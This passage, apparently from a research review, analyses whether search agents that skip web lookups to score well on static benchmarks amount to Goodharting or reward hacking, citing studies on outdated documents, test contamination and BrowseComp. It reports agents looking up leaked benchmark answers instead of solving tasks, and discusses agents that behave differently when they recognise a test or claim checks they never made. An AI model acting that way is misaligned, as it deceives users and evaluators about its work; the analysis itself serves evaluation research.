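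In medicine, a neutrally worded old document overturned 30% of correct answers from Llama-3.1-8B and 37% from Qwen2.5-7B. When the prompt also told the models to follow the document over their prior knowledge, the figures rose to 66% and 75%. Old documents overturned 74 of 83 correct medical answers from GPT-5.5, a stronger model, but only 12 of 46 in law. The study's standard prompt includes the instruction to follow the document, so much of GPT-5.5's loss may come from following that instruction.

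Under the same instruction, current documents corrected between 97% and 100% of the open-weight models' medical errors and overturned no correct answers. Whether a lookup helps therefore depends on how often search returns an outdated page. Qwen2.5-7B got 51 of the 87 medical questions right from memory. Outdated documents overturned 39 of those answers, and current ones fixed 35 of the 36 errors. If x is the share of outdated pages, retrieval roughly improves the total when 35(1 − x) > 39x, or when x is below about 47%.

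For GPT-5.5, the limit is far lower. If it answered all 87 medical questions, current pages could fix only four errors, while outdated pages could overturn 74 correct answers, so retrieval would do more harm than good once more than about 5% of pages were outdated. A model that answers more questions correctly from memory therefore needs search results with fewer outdated pages. But if changes after the training cutoff left GPT-5.5 with only 70 of the 87 right, and it remained just as easy to mislead, the limit would rise to about 21%.

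This is the strongest evidence for the second premise, but it concerns facts that change, where skipping lookups is least justified. Claude Opus 4.5 correctly answered every question about long-settled medical reversals, but only 87% of those about recent ones. GPT-4o answered 76% correctly. An agent that never searched would avoid outdated pages but still make these errors.

A better remedy is to help the agent recognise an outdated page. Ahmed and colleagues showed models the same old document under two evaluation dates, one before the advice changed and one after. Given only the dates, Qwen2.5-72B switched to the new answer in 6 of 50 cases. When the prompt stated when the old advice had stopped applying, it switched in all 50. Real web pages seldom include such a notice. Ranking documents partly by date helped less, reducing poisoning by 4.6 to 10 points when the dates were accurate.

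### Whether models know when to search

The most relevant evidence for the third premise comes from a study of four chatbots in September 2026. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) collected 171,264 conversations donated by 613 users. They gave the same 1,000 prompts to one model from each of four companies and let each model decide when to search. They then switched search off and reran the prompts that had triggered it. A grading model scored factuality from 1 to 5.

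| Model | Prompts searched | Factuality with search | Same prompts, search off | Prompts not searched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-chat | 140 | 3.50 | 2.81 | 3.97 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 825 | 3.29 | 3.41 | 4.36 |
| Grok-4.3 | 766 | 3.81 | 3.30 | 4.42 |
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | 584 | 3.13 | 2.50 | 3.85 |

GPT-5.3-chat rarely searched and gained a lot when it did. Claude searched almost six times as often, and its answers were slightly more factual but less complete without search. All four models scored highest on the prompts where they didn't search, and Amani and colleagues conclude that models are quite good at judging when they don't need to search.

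One objection is that the unsearched prompts were easier, and the table suggests that they were. In its last two columns, where no model searches, every model scores about one point higher on the prompts it had chosen not to search. The third premise partly predicts this, since a good agent skips the lookup when a question is easy for it. But a prompt can also be easy because it doesn't ask for facts. Half of the 1,000 prompts came from conversations in which ChatGPT had originally not searched, and the grading instructions define factuality as internal consistency for creative requests. A model that searched for every factual question and never for a poem would also score highest on its unsearched prompts, without showing that it can tell what it knows from what it doesn't.

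The researchers switched search off where models had used it, but did not force models to search where they had not, so the table doesn't show how many of GPT-5.3-chat's 860 unsearched answers a lookup would have improved. Claude searched for at least 685 of those prompts, so the two models made different choices on most of the sample. Their knowledge may differ, but probably not by enough to explain the sixfold difference in how often they searched.

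A second objection is that the grading model saw only the question and the response, with no reference answer. It had to judge whether the information was up to date, but it had a knowledge cutoff of its own. It could give full marks to an answer that had recently become false, or mark down a correct new answer found by searching. Either mistake would favour answers from memory, and could easily account for Claude's small gain of 0.12 points from switching search off.

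The check against human ratings was also weak. Three annotators scored 30 responses, and their agreement on factuality was barely above chance (a weighted kappa of 0.005, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The grading model's score was within one point of their median two-thirds of the time, but a one-point margin is lenient on a five-point scale.

Memory did worse in a different part of the study, which used a grading model that could search the web. In answers for which ChatGPT searched the web, claims supported by the adjacent citation averaged 3.47 for factuality. Claims that the researchers couldn't trace to any cited or retrieved page, and that probably came from memory, averaged 2.84. This gap may exaggerate the difference, because claims with a published source are easier to confirm. Still, it suggests that the grading method can change how reliable memory appears.

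### What else influences the decision to search

How often a model searches depends partly on its instructions, not only on whether it needs to search. Amani and colleagues tested this with three OpenAI models, using published copies of the system prompts that set out when each one should search. With its own instructions, which favor searching too much over too little, o4-mini searched on 634 of the 1,000 prompts. With GPT-5.3-chat's instructions, it searched on 478, about a quarter fewer. Giving o4-mini's instructions to GPT-5.3-chat raised its count only from 140 to 169. Most of the difference between the models therefore remained after the swap.

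In the donated conversations, search use rose over time on all four services, and reasoning models searched more than others. Searches were among the most frequent for travel and shopping and near the least frequent for programming and mathematics, so the models respond to the kind of question. The rise also counts against the simple claim that commercial pressure to cut costs is already making chatbots stop searching. It doesn't show that the additional searches were useful, and users' questions may also have changed.

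Wu and colleagues come closer to testing the third premise directly, because they ran every question both with and without search. The "random choice" column in the table below is calculated from their averages and shows the expected score if a model made the same number of searches but chose at random which questions to search on.

| Model | Never search | Always search | Own choice (share searched) | Random choice | Best choice in hindsight |
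|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.72 (30%) | 0.66 | 0.81 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.80 (56%) | 0.76 | 0.88 |
| Mistral3.1-24B | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.70 (0%) | 0.70 | 0.88 |
| Llama3.2-3B | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.70 (100%) | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.85 (32%) | 0.85 | 0.94 |

GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-30B-A3B were better than chance at choosing when to search. Mistral never searched and Llama always did, so neither distinguished between questions. GPT-5.5 did no better than chance, even though it was the strongest model in the test. Part of the large room for improvement suggested by its hindsight score of 0.94 comes from random variation. That figure takes the better of two scores for each question, and GPT-5.5's answers varied randomly from run to run, so it would beat the average even if search had no effect.

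The models may contain more information about their own knowledge than they use. Wu and colleagues trained small classifiers on the internal activations of the six open-weight models to predict whether the model needed a search. For most of the models, the classifier was more accurate than the model's own report. Using the classifier to decide when to search raised Mistral's score from 0.70 to 0.79. Predicting whether a search would help was much harder, because that also depends on what the search returns.

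None of these experiments tests whether a model can detect that a fact may have changed. Testing that would require comparing how often the model skips lookups for stable facts and for changing ones. The evidence for the third premise is therefore about k and provides almost no information about s.

### From wasted lookups to fewer lookups

*The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026) reports that even leading models called a tool in about a fifth of cases where every available tool was irrelevant. But the simplest way to cut wasted calls, a prompt that discourages tool use, works badly. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) reports that such prompts reduced calls on tasks of every difficulty, including hard tasks that needed the calls.

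Asking models to reason before acting made them somewhat more selective on easy tasks, but it also suppressed necessary calls on hard ones. Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy fell from 83.1% to 47.9% because it described the calls it intended to make and then failed to issue them in a valid form, which is more a failure of execution than of judgment. If about 41% of an agent's searches are superfluous, simply telling it to search less will probably also eliminate some of the other 59%.

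## What would make skipped lookups a case of Goodharting

A static benchmark that ranks agents by cost encourages developers to reduce lookups, much as a prompt to search less encourages an agent to, regardless of which lookups the agent drops. Whether the result counts as Goodharting depends on which of the word's several meanings is used.

### Goodhart's law and its four variants

In a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart wrote that a statistical pattern tends to break down once policymakers try to use it for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) defines a Goodhart effect more generally as optimisation destroying the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy, and describes four variants.

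The regressional variant comes from noise. If a score is the goal plus random error, the top scorer probably had some luck, so its score overstates its quality. For an agent with 90% accuracy on a 165-question test, the standard error is 2.3 points, enough to reorder many agents on a leaderboard. This happens with every imperfect measure and isn't specific to lookups.

In the extremal variant, optimisation moves into a range where the relationship between the proxy and the goal changes. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low in winds above its design limit, so its readings are a poor guide to damage in a severe storm.

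In the causal variant, someone's intervention breaks the link between the metric and the goal. A teacher who trains students in general test-taking skills may raise their scores on two related tests, but a student's score on one then predicts their score on the other less well. In the adversarial variant, other people respond to the metric for their own ends. In a story that may not be true, British officials in colonial India paid for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect the reward.

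The extremal variant fits skipped lookups best. As long as all agents check changeable facts about equally often, the one that knows more fixed facts will usually be the better assistant, so a static test will rank agents sensibly. Once developers also optimise for low cost, agents may reach a range where they hardly search at all. The score then still measures what they know, but no longer indicates whether their answers are current. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of theoretical problems with AI agents, compares the extremal variant to extrapolating beyond the data and notes that such a sharp change is hard to anticipate.

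The causal and adversarial variants of Goodhart's law describe two ways agents might come to skip lookups. In the causal variant, a developer intervenes on an agent's habit of checking by training it on static questions and penalizing each search. In the adversarial variant, a developer exploits the metric by removing search because the test never requires it.

### Two agents that a static test cannot separate

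Suppose two agents each answer 90% of a static test correctly, at equal cost. Neither looks anything up, because every question is about a fixed fact. In real use, 30% of questions are about facts that can change, and a fifth of those facts have changed since the agents' knowledge cutoff. One agent looks up every changeable fact, and the other never looks anything up.

The memory-only agent is out of date on 0.3 × 0.2 = 6% of questions, so it answers 0.90 × 0.94 = 84.6% correctly. The careful agent stays at 90% if its lookups are as reliable as its memory of unchanged facts. The table adds two agents built on a newer model with 97% of the answers in memory, under the same assumption about lookups.

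| Agent | Correct on the static test | Correct in use |
|---|---|---|
| Older model, looks up changeable facts | 90% | 90% |
| Older model, memory only | 90% | 84.6% |
| Newer model, looks up changeable facts | 97% | 97% |
| Newer model, memory only | 97% | 91.2% |

The 5.4-point gap between the two older agents amounts to 54 errors over 1,000 questions. The careful agent avoids these errors by making 300 lookups, which cost only $3 at one cent each. The lookups are worthwhile if an error costs more than about 5.6 cents.

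A static test's ranking of the two older agents depends on its questions. If every fact is plainly fixed, they tie. If some facts look changeable but aren't, the careful agent pays for lookups that the other skips. At the prices given earlier for Claude Sonnet 5.5, looking up one test question in ten would raise the careful agent's bill from $2.20 to $3.70 per 1,000 questions without improving its accuracy. If the test has the same mix of questions as real use, but with answers frozen at the cutoff, the careful agent loses points when it looks up current answers that differ from the key. It then scores about 85% and the memory-only agent 90%, the reverse of their results in real use.

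To detect the difference, a tester needs questions from real use with current answers. The exact test described earlier requires the agents to differ on at least six questions, with only the careful agent correct on all of them. Such questions make up 5.4% of the total, so the tester would need about 110 questions on average, and more if the agents also differed for other reasons.

### Two definitions of reward hacking

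Researchers who train AI systems study this problem under the name of reward hacking, in which a system does well by the reward it learns from but badly by the one its designers had in mind. To apply their definitions to search agents, let

score: S = a_frozen − w·C_test

usefulness: U = a_current − C_use/L

Here a_frozen is the share of frozen answers the agent matches, a_current is the share of users' questions it answers correctly today, and C_test and C_use are its average costs per question on the test and in use. L is the cost of an error, and w is the weight a leaderboard's reader gives to cost. If an error costs $1, the older careful agent's usefulness is 0.900 − 0.003 = 0.897, and the older memory-only agent's is 0.846.

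Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call two reward functions hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, so here each agent is a policy. The score and usefulness form a hackable pair if there are two agents, x and y, for which

S(x) < S(y) and U(x) > U(y)

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally valuable to the owner. If its reward covers the attic and bedroom but not the kitchen, a worse result never scores higher than a better one, though the two sometimes score the same. If the reward covers only the attic, the robot scores higher for cleaning the attic alone than for cleaning the other two rooms, even though the owner would prefer the two rooms. Leaving something out of a reward is safe only if it matters little compared with what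 remains.

By this definition, the tie between the two older agents does not make the static test hackable, because both inequalities must be strict. But a slightly better memory would break the tie. A memory-only agent that knows a share m of the answers is right on 0.94·m of questions in use. If m is between 90% and about 95%, it beats the careful agent on the test but is less useful.

Skalse and colleagues prove that if every possible policy is allowed, including random ones, two reward functions are always hackable unless they rank all policies identically or one of them is constant. Exceptions always exist for a finite set of policies, such as the entries on a leaderboard. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes the standard as particularly strict, and Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable reward may never lead to hacking. Their definition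 shows that a static benchmark can favour the worse agent, but it can't settle whether this has happened with a particular agent.

For that, the definition from Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, is more useful. It compares the optimised agent with a base policy, meaning the behaviour that the designers had in mind when they chose the proxy. The proxy must correlate with the true reward under the base policy. Reward hacking occurs if an agent optimised for the proxy has a lower true reward than the base policy:

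U(optimised agent) < U(base policy)

In one simulation, a few self-driving cars share a road with human drivers, and the proxy is average speed. In ordinary driving, journeys are shorter when average speed is higher. But the self-driving cars, when optimised for average speed, block the on-ramps, which speeds up traffic on the highway and leaves drivers stuck on the ramps.

Suppose the base policy is the older careful agent, and we mark each answer it gives in use against both the current key and a frozen one. About 84.6% of the answers are right by both keys, 5.4% only by the current key, and 10% by neither. The correlation between the two marks is 0.78, so the frozen key is a reasonable proxy for the current one. If the developer then raises the score by dropping all lookups, usefulness falls from 0.897 to 0.846, which is reward hacking. But if the earlier agent had worked from memory and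 known only 80% of the answers, its usefulness would have been 0.752, and the agent that skips lookups would be an improvement.

Another of their simulations is a closer parallel, because the proxy gives too much weight to cost. A program doses insulin for diabetic patients using a reward that prioritises saving money on insulin. On patient health, where higher is better, the base policy scored −72,600 and the optimised program −599,000. When Laidlaw and colleagues penalised the program for moving away from the base policy's behaviour, the best version scored −47,600. So optimising a reward that overweights cost can still improve on the base policy if the program's behaviour stays close to it. For search agents, this supports cutting lookups gradually and checking the effect on users.

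### Has the agent become less useful?

Under this definition, the first of three criteria for judging skipped lookups is whether the agent is less useful than the one it replaced. In the table, the newer memory-only agent answers 91.2% of questions correctly in use, slightly more than the older careful agent, so it passes when compared with its predecessor. But the same model would reach 97% if it looked up changeable facts. Because each generation of models tends to know more, developers could let agents check less and less for years while each one remained better than the last. A fairer comparison is between the new agent and the same model with the old agent's lookup habits.

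The result also depends on who uses the agent. An agent that answers only from memory loses nothing on quiz questions about ancient Rome, but it would do much worse in a newsroom.

### Would it have checked a changeable fact?

The second criterion is whether the agent skips lookups selectively or indiscriminately. A tester can use pairs of questions that differ mainly in whether the answer can change, such as who was chancellor of Germany in 1995 and who is chancellor now. A selective agent answers the first from memory and looks up the second. Both kinds of agent may score the same, so the tester has to read the logs. The stakes must also be high enough for the lookup rule to favour checking.

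Some agents would pass this test for the wrong reason. An agent might search only when a question contains a word like "now" or "latest". It would then skip the search when asked whether Saturn has more moons than Jupiter, even though the answer could change as astronomers find new moons. The tester therefore needs to include questions whose answers can change but which don't contain such words. An agent that always searches would also pass, and although it would be wasteful, it would not be skipping lookups.

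An agent may also have a sound habit of checking but wrongly believe that a particular fact is fixed. That is an ordinary mistake, unless training on frozen answers taught it to treat such facts as fixed. The criterion doesn't apply to closed-book tests, because an agent without tools can't show whether it would have used them.

### Does skipping defeat the purpose of the test?

The third criterion depends on what a leaderboard is meant to measure. *AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor et al.) distinguishes four levels of generality for benchmarks. The more general a benchmark is meant to be, the more its held-out questions, which developers do not see, should differ from the public ones. The last column below applies this to lookups.

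| What the benchmark claims to cover | What it should hold out | Suitable held-out questions for a search agent |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed kind of problem | New examples of the same kind | New questions about fixed facts |
| One task under changing conditions | Examples from changed conditions | Questions whose answers have changed since the cutoff |
| Any task in one domain | Unseen tasks | Unfamiliar kinds of research, on both fixed and changing facts |
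| Any domain | Unseen domains | Fields where facts change at very different rates |

Kapoor and colleagues examined 17 agent benchmarks and found that only five had suitable held-out data, even counting those with just a stated plan to add it. Of the eight that claimed to cover a whole domain, only one qualified.

Their case study is WebArena, which tests agents on copies of websites such as Reddit and GitLab. The leading agent at the time, STeP, completed 35.8% of tasks, over ten points more than the next best. It used rules written for the specific tasks in the benchmark. For example, it opened a user's Reddit profile by adding a fixed ending to the web address. That would stop working if Reddit changed its address format, but the copies in WebArena never change. A memory-only agent similarly depends on the benchmark's facts staying the same.

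SimpleQA claims to measure accuracy on short factual questions whose answers should not change, so it belongs in the first row, and answering from memory does not defeat its purpose. But if a company cites the score as evidence that its agent is a reliable research assistant, that belongs in the second row, and the score can mislead because the test lacks the questions needed to support the claim.

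A harder case is when people write benchmark questions to require searching and a model answers them from memory. Users lose nothing, because the answers are correct, and the model may still look up facts that can change. But the score no longer measures the ability to search.

Whether that case counts as Goodharting depends on how much harm the term implies. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) distinguishes a weak form from a strong one, in which the highest values of a measure coincide with lower values of the goal. Applied loosely to lookups, the weak form would be skipping that raises the score without making the agent more useful, and the strong form would be skipping that makes the agent less useful than the same model with its earlier lookup behavior. An agent that fails only the second criterion may do no harm in its present use, but would do harm if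 people started asking it about things that change.

### Whether intent matters

Both definitions of reward hacking compare results, regardless of intent, and Kapoor and colleagues similarly note that developers may take shortcuts without meaning to. STeP's design made sense for its developers' goal of creating reusable routines for tasks known in advance, but the leaderboard still misled anyone looking for an agent that could handle real websites. Similarly, a developer who trains an agent to search less just to reduce customers' bills could produce one that no longer checks.

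The adversarial variant of Goodhart's law is different because its definition refers to another party's goals. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, a forum post, objects that this category is too broad and, less confidently, that it mixes a definition about agents with statistical ones. The second objection is somewhat persuasive here. If one developer removes lookups to climb a leaderboard and another does so to save money, but their agents behave the same way, their users get the same outdated answers.

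The model itself could also be the adversary. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes adversarial Goodharting as a trained model actively manipulating the measure, and treats this as beyond the models it studied. An agent that searched less only when it recognised a benchmark would be an example, and its benchmark logs would be a poor guide to its behaviour with users.

Intent does matter for choosing a remedy. A developer who hadn't noticed the problem may fix it after seeing results on questions about changed facts. A developer who cares only about rank may train on those questions as soon as they are public, so the benchmark's makers would have to keep them secret. Kapoor and colleagues assign the main responsibility to benchmark makers, because designing a test without shortcuts is much easier than checking every agent for them.

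### Memorised test questions

A model may have seen a test question and its answer in training. The log then looks the same as it does for ordinary skipping, with a correct answer and no lookup. Rewording the question can help distinguish the two cases, because a model that has learned the fact can usually still answer, while one that has memorised the test item may fail. As an extreme case, Kapoor and colleagues point out that a program containing only a list of answers could score 100% on many agent benchmarks.

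It is difficult to tell from the training data alone whether a model learned an answer legitimately or memorised it from the test. In *Information-Seeking Agents in the Wild*, Dammu (2026) searched C4, a large collection of web text, for passages that overlapped with questions from five benchmarks. He found a match for 11.5% of SimpleQA's questions, and for 4.2% when he searched for the question and answer together. But the standard version of C4 comes from a 2019 web crawl, five years before OpenAI released SimpleQA, so these matches are unlikely to be copies of the test. One of Dammu's examples, from another benchmark, is an *Encyclopaedia Britannica* page on the Anglo-Zanzibar War, the shortest war in history. A model that learned the answer from that page learned it legitimately. Dammu presents such matches as evidence of possible exposure, not of memorisation, and many of them may only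 show where a model's legitimate knowledge comes from.

### Answers leaked online

An agent can also cheat by looking things up if its search finds a copy of the test. In *Search-Time Data Contamination*, Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) ran three Perplexity search agents on three benchmarks and checked the logs for copies on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share datasets. The agents retrieved copies for about 3.4% of questions on Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult test of expert knowledge, and for about 1% on SimpleQA. In one case, an agent dropped its own calculation and used the answer it had found.

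When Han and colleagues blocked Hugging Face, accuracy on the affected questions fell by about 15%, which would be only about half a point over the whole of Humanity's Last Exam. Their check would have missed copies on other sites. The problem also varies a great deal between search tools, since agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI almost never retrieved a Hugging Face link. In the logs of their Holistic Agent Leaderboard, Kapoor and colleagues also found that some agents searched for the benchmark on Hugging Face instead of solving the task.

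A later study shows why a link to a benchmark is weak evidence of cheating. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested an agent called Tongyi DeepResearch on six sets of medical questions. On one set, MedQA, the agent was right 88.0% of the time when its search results included links to benchmark or exam sites, and 92.8% when they didn't. Pages containing both the question and its answer had a much larger effect. After the agent retrieved one, its accuracy on MedQA rose from 8% to 90%.

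Wang and colleagues estimate the overall inflation at up to 4%. That figure appears to come from 149 questions in Humanity's Last Exam, on which the agent scored 24.8% overall and 20.8% where no suspicious link appeared. But the agent retrieved a leaked answer for only three of the 149, so leaked answers can explain at most two of the four points. The rest may reflect a difference in difficulty between questions with and without suspicious links. Leaks also matter less when a model can already answer the questions without them. Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing the question and answer for 60 of 100 MedQA questions, but it scored 99% with search and 97% without.

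Looking up a leaked answer defeats the purpose of a test as surely as recalling a memorised one, so the number of lookups is a poor measure of how carefully an agent works. Some testers prevent leaks by removing web access, as *Can AI Agents Answer Your Data Questions?* (2026) did to stop agents from downloading the correct labels. That makes sense for a test of data analysis, but with a general assistant it also prevents testers from seeing whether the agent would check a fact that may have changed. Han and colleagues warn against using offline tests as a substitute for measuring what models can do online.

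### Claiming a check that never happened

An agent may answer from memory but say that it checked a source. If the answer is correct, it gets full marks on a static test, and the agent may pass all three criteria. The claim that it checked is still false, and can do harm even if the lookup was unnecessary. A user who reads that a date comes from a ministry's website has less reason to check it, and may repeat the claim to others.

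A tester can catch this by comparing the answer with the log, but users seldom have the log. Wang and colleagues note that commercial research agents return a summary and a list of links, not the full record of their searches. An agent can skip the same lookup and still let the user decide whether to check, by saying that it is answering from memory and giving its knowledge cutoff.

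## What static search benchmarks measure when models already know the answers

BrowseComp, which OpenAI released in April 2025, is a set of 1,266 questions designed to require long web searches. Many read like riddles. Numerama's *OpenAI lance un défi inédit pour départager ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok et Perplexity* (2025) reproduces one about a fictional character who sometimes breaks the fourth wall, is known for his humour, has a backstory involving selfless ascetics, and appeared in a television show of fewer than 50 episodes between the 1960s and the 1980s. The answer is Plastic Man. Someone who has never heard of him could search for hours, but a fan of old comics, or a language model trained on text about them, might guess the name and confirm it in a minute.

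Scores have risen quickly. OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro led with 59.5% in a comparison Google published in December 2025, according to The Decoder's *Google opens updated Deep Research Agent to developers with new API*. By June, R&D World (2026) listed 84.4% for GPT-5.5 and 88.0% for Claude Mythos 5, which reached 93.3% with several agents working together. The best current score may be higher, since OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes the newer model as state of the art at browsing. Better searching surely accounts for some of the rise, but models can also answer more of the questions without searching.

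### Answering BrowseComp without search

In *LiveBrowseComp*, Fan and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two by testing six recent models without any tools, giving each model four attempts at every question. MiniMax M2.5 answered 44.5% of BrowseComp questions correctly at least once, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered 20.4%. Kimi K2.6 reached 62.0% on BrowseComp-ZH, a Chinese counterpart. The average across the six models and four benchmarks (the other two were GAIA and Humanity's Last Exam) was 38.9%.

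Pass@4 counts a question as solved if any of four attempts succeeds, so it overstates how often a single answer would be right. MiniMax's accuracy per attempt could be anywhere from 11.1%, if it got each solved question right only once, to 44.5%, if it got each one right all four times. The prompt also told models to make their best guess when uncertain. But pass@4 is arguably more relevant for an agent that can search, because the agent can think of several candidates and look for confirmation of each.

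Tools raised MiniMax's score by 28.5 points to 73.0% and DeepSeek's by 49.4 points to 69.8%, so two agents with nearly the same score on a search benchmark gained very different amounts from searching. The difference may be smaller than it looks, because DeepSeek's closed-book test was run with its reasoning mode off, while the Kimi and GLM models could reason at length before answering.

Fan and colleagues point out that a model doesn't need to have seen a benchmark's questions to answer them from memory. Leaked answers and memorised test items are separate problems. Training on a wide range of text will teach a model some of the facts that any fixed set of questions covers, and each new generation will usually learn more of them.

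### Searching when the evidence is missing

The team then used BrowseComp-Plus to test what agents do when a search can't confirm what they remember. This benchmark pairs BrowseComp questions with a fixed library of documents and labels each document by whether it supports the answer. The team removed all the supporting documents and left the irrelevant and misleading ones, so the agents could still search but would find nothing to support the correct answer. The table gives pass@4.

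| Model | No search | Search with supporting documents removed |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 44.5% | 8.0% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 25.5% | 2.3% |
| GLM 5.1 | 23.3% | 9.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 22.5% | 7.0% |
| GLM 5.0 | 21.3% | 7.4% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 19.7% | 2.8% |
| Average | 26.1% | 6.2% |

Every model did far worse with this crippled search than with no search. Fan and colleagues call the underlying problem intrinsic knowledge dependence. They argue that agents guess from memory and use the web mainly to confirm the guess, so the process fails when they can't find confirmation.

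Deferring too much to search explains the collapse at least as well as checking too little does. An agent that relied too heavily on memory would have kept its remembered answer and scored about 26%. These agents seem to have given up correct answers because they found no support for them. In the lookup rule's terms, the experiment pushed q, the reliability of a lookup, far below k, the reliability of memory, but the agents kept trusting the lookup.

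Some deference would be reasonable on the real web. Suppose an agent thinks its candidate has a 25% chance of being right. If the candidate is right, a search finds support for it 80% of the time, and if it is wrong, a search finds misleading support 10% of the time. After a search that finds nothing, the chance that the candidate is right falls to

(0.25 × 0.2) / (0.25 × 0.2 + 0.75 × 0.9) ≈ 7%

In the experiment, an empty search was not evidence against a candidate answer, because the researchers had removed the support for correct answers. The agents could not have known this. Even so, an agent that must answer should drop its candidate only for a more likely one, however unlikely the candidate now seems.

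The instructions may also have contributed. The default prompt for the search runs called for rigorous research and cross-checking across diverse sources, while the closed-book prompt called for a best guess. A model following the search prompt might decline to give an answer it could not source, which the scoring counts as a failure. A cleaner experiment would allow guessing equally in both conditions and record how often the agent reached the correct answer in its reasoning and then abandoned it.

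The team's analysis of search logs is more troubling. For every model they examined, more than half of the queries rested on information that first appeared in the model's own reasoning, not in anything it had retrieved. That is a sensible way to solve a riddle, since a person looking for Plastic Man would also think of candidates and check them. But an agent can evidently make many lookups and learn little from them, because when a search returned a document that supported the answer, the agents used it within the next three rounds only 25–32% of the time.

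### Questions about the last 90 days

Fan and colleagues built a benchmark of 335 questions to measure search without help from memory. The question writers started from recent entries in six databases covering news, films, video games, software vulnerabilities, sports and earthquakes. Each question had to depend on at least one fact from the previous 90 days. The team excluded famous events because developers may add those to a model soon after they happen. Reviewers looked for older pages and discarded a question if these could replace all the recent ones. They also discarded any question that one of three testers solved within 30 minutes.

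A separate group of people then attempted questions from both benchmarks, spending at least two hours on a question before giving up. They solved 30% of the questions from BrowseComp and 31% of those from LiveBrowseComp. Agents did much worse on the new questions. Without tools, every model scored below 2%. With tools, the average accuracy over four attempts was:

| Model | BrowseComp | LiveBrowseComp | Drop in points |
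|---|---|---|---|
| Seed 2.0 | 77.3% | 41.5% | 35.8 |
| GPT 5.4 | 72.1% | 43.2% | 28.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.3% | 41.4% | 27.9 |
| GLM 5.1 | 68.0% | 33.9% | 34.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.0% | 40.0% | 27.0 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 62.4% | 31.7% | 30.7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 61.4% | 38.3% | 23.1 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 60.6% | 30.5% | 30.1 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 60.4% | 28.0% | 32.4 |
| GLM 5.0 | 59.0% | 28.5% | 30.5 |
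| DeepSeek v3.2 | 51.4% | 37.6% | 13.8 |

The average drop is 29 points. Newer models would probably score higher on both benchmarks, and so would commercial agents that summarise earlier steps to save space, which the team did not allow.

Agents also took longer on LiveBrowseComp. They finished many BrowseComp questions within a few turns, but few LiveBrowseComp questions that quickly. On a cost-ranked leaderboard, an agent that remembers likely answers to BrowseComp questions would therefore look cheaper as well as more accurate. Such an agent might still look up its answers, since it could recall a candidate and confirm it with one search, which may be enough. But its score would still be a poor estimate of how it would do on a question where it recalls no candidate.

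LiveBrowseComp also doesn't test for outdated answers from memory, the error that matters most in the dispute over skipped lookups. The benchmark excludes events whose answers might change during the 90-day window, and a model that has no information about an event has no outdated answer to give. For example, one question leads from a software flaw disclosed in 2026 to a similar, older flaw in an email marketing tool, and the answer is the older flaw's year, 2020. The agent must find new information to answer, but it doesn't have to detect that stored information is out of date.

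### Does memory explain the gap?

The human results are the best evidence that it does. People found the two sets equally hard, so the new questions are probably not harder in themselves. The obvious advantage models have on the old ones is that they know more of the answers.

But if memory explained most of the gap, models that answered more questions from memory should have lost more points. MiniMax answered 44.5% of the BrowseComp-Plus questions without search, about twice as many as each of the other five models in that test. It then lost 32.4 points on the new benchmark, while the other five lost an average of 29.7. Six models are too few to be conclusive, and MiniMax could presumably have found some of the remembered answers by searching anyway. Still, the 2.7-point difference is much smaller than we would expect if memory were the main cause.

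Fan and colleagues also argue that rankings on static benchmarks no longer reliably predict performance. Their evidence is a drop in rank correlation, which is 1 when two benchmarks put the models in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. The correlation was 0.87 between BrowseComp and its Chinese counterpart, but 0.74 between BrowseComp and LiveBrowseComp. With only eleven models, a 95% confidence interval around 0.74 runs from roughly 0.2 to 0.9, so the drop could easily be due to chance. Most of the disagreement also comes from one model, DeepSeek v3.2, which ranked last on BrowseComp and sixth on LiveBrowseComp. The rounded scores in the table give a correlation of 0.77 with that model and 0.92 without it, so BrowseComp scores were still quite a good guide to choosing among these agents.

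The gaps between models' scores also shrank, which the team attributes to the loss of a knowledge advantage. But the ratio of the best score to the worst barely changed, at about one and a half on both benchmarks.

Another possible explanation for the drop is that new facts are harder to find. *LiveSearchBench* (2025) provides some evidence, because it applies one procedure to two periods. A program compares two snapshots of Wikidata, a public database of facts, and turns new and changed entries into questions with a single answer. One batch of 300 questions comes from changes in late 2021, which the models had probably seen in training. The other comes from changes between May and August 2025, after their cutoffs. Qwen2.5-14B, the largest model in the test, scored as follows:

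| | Changes from 2021 | Changes from 2025 | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| From memory | 20.9% | 7.0% | 13.9 |
| With retrieved passages | 52.8% | 26.6% | 26.2 |
| Gain from retrieval, in points | 31.9 | 19.6 | |

The paper concludes that retrieval matters more for new facts. Retrieval did multiply the score by more on the 2025 questions (3.8) than on the older ones (2.5), but it added fewer points. From the older questions to the 2025 ones, accuracy with retrieval fell by almost twice as many points as accuracy from memory. Search itself seems to work worse on recent facts, perhaps because search indexes have little text about new and obscure subjects. The same could be true of LiveBrowseComp, although the people who attempted it also relied on web search and had no such trouble.

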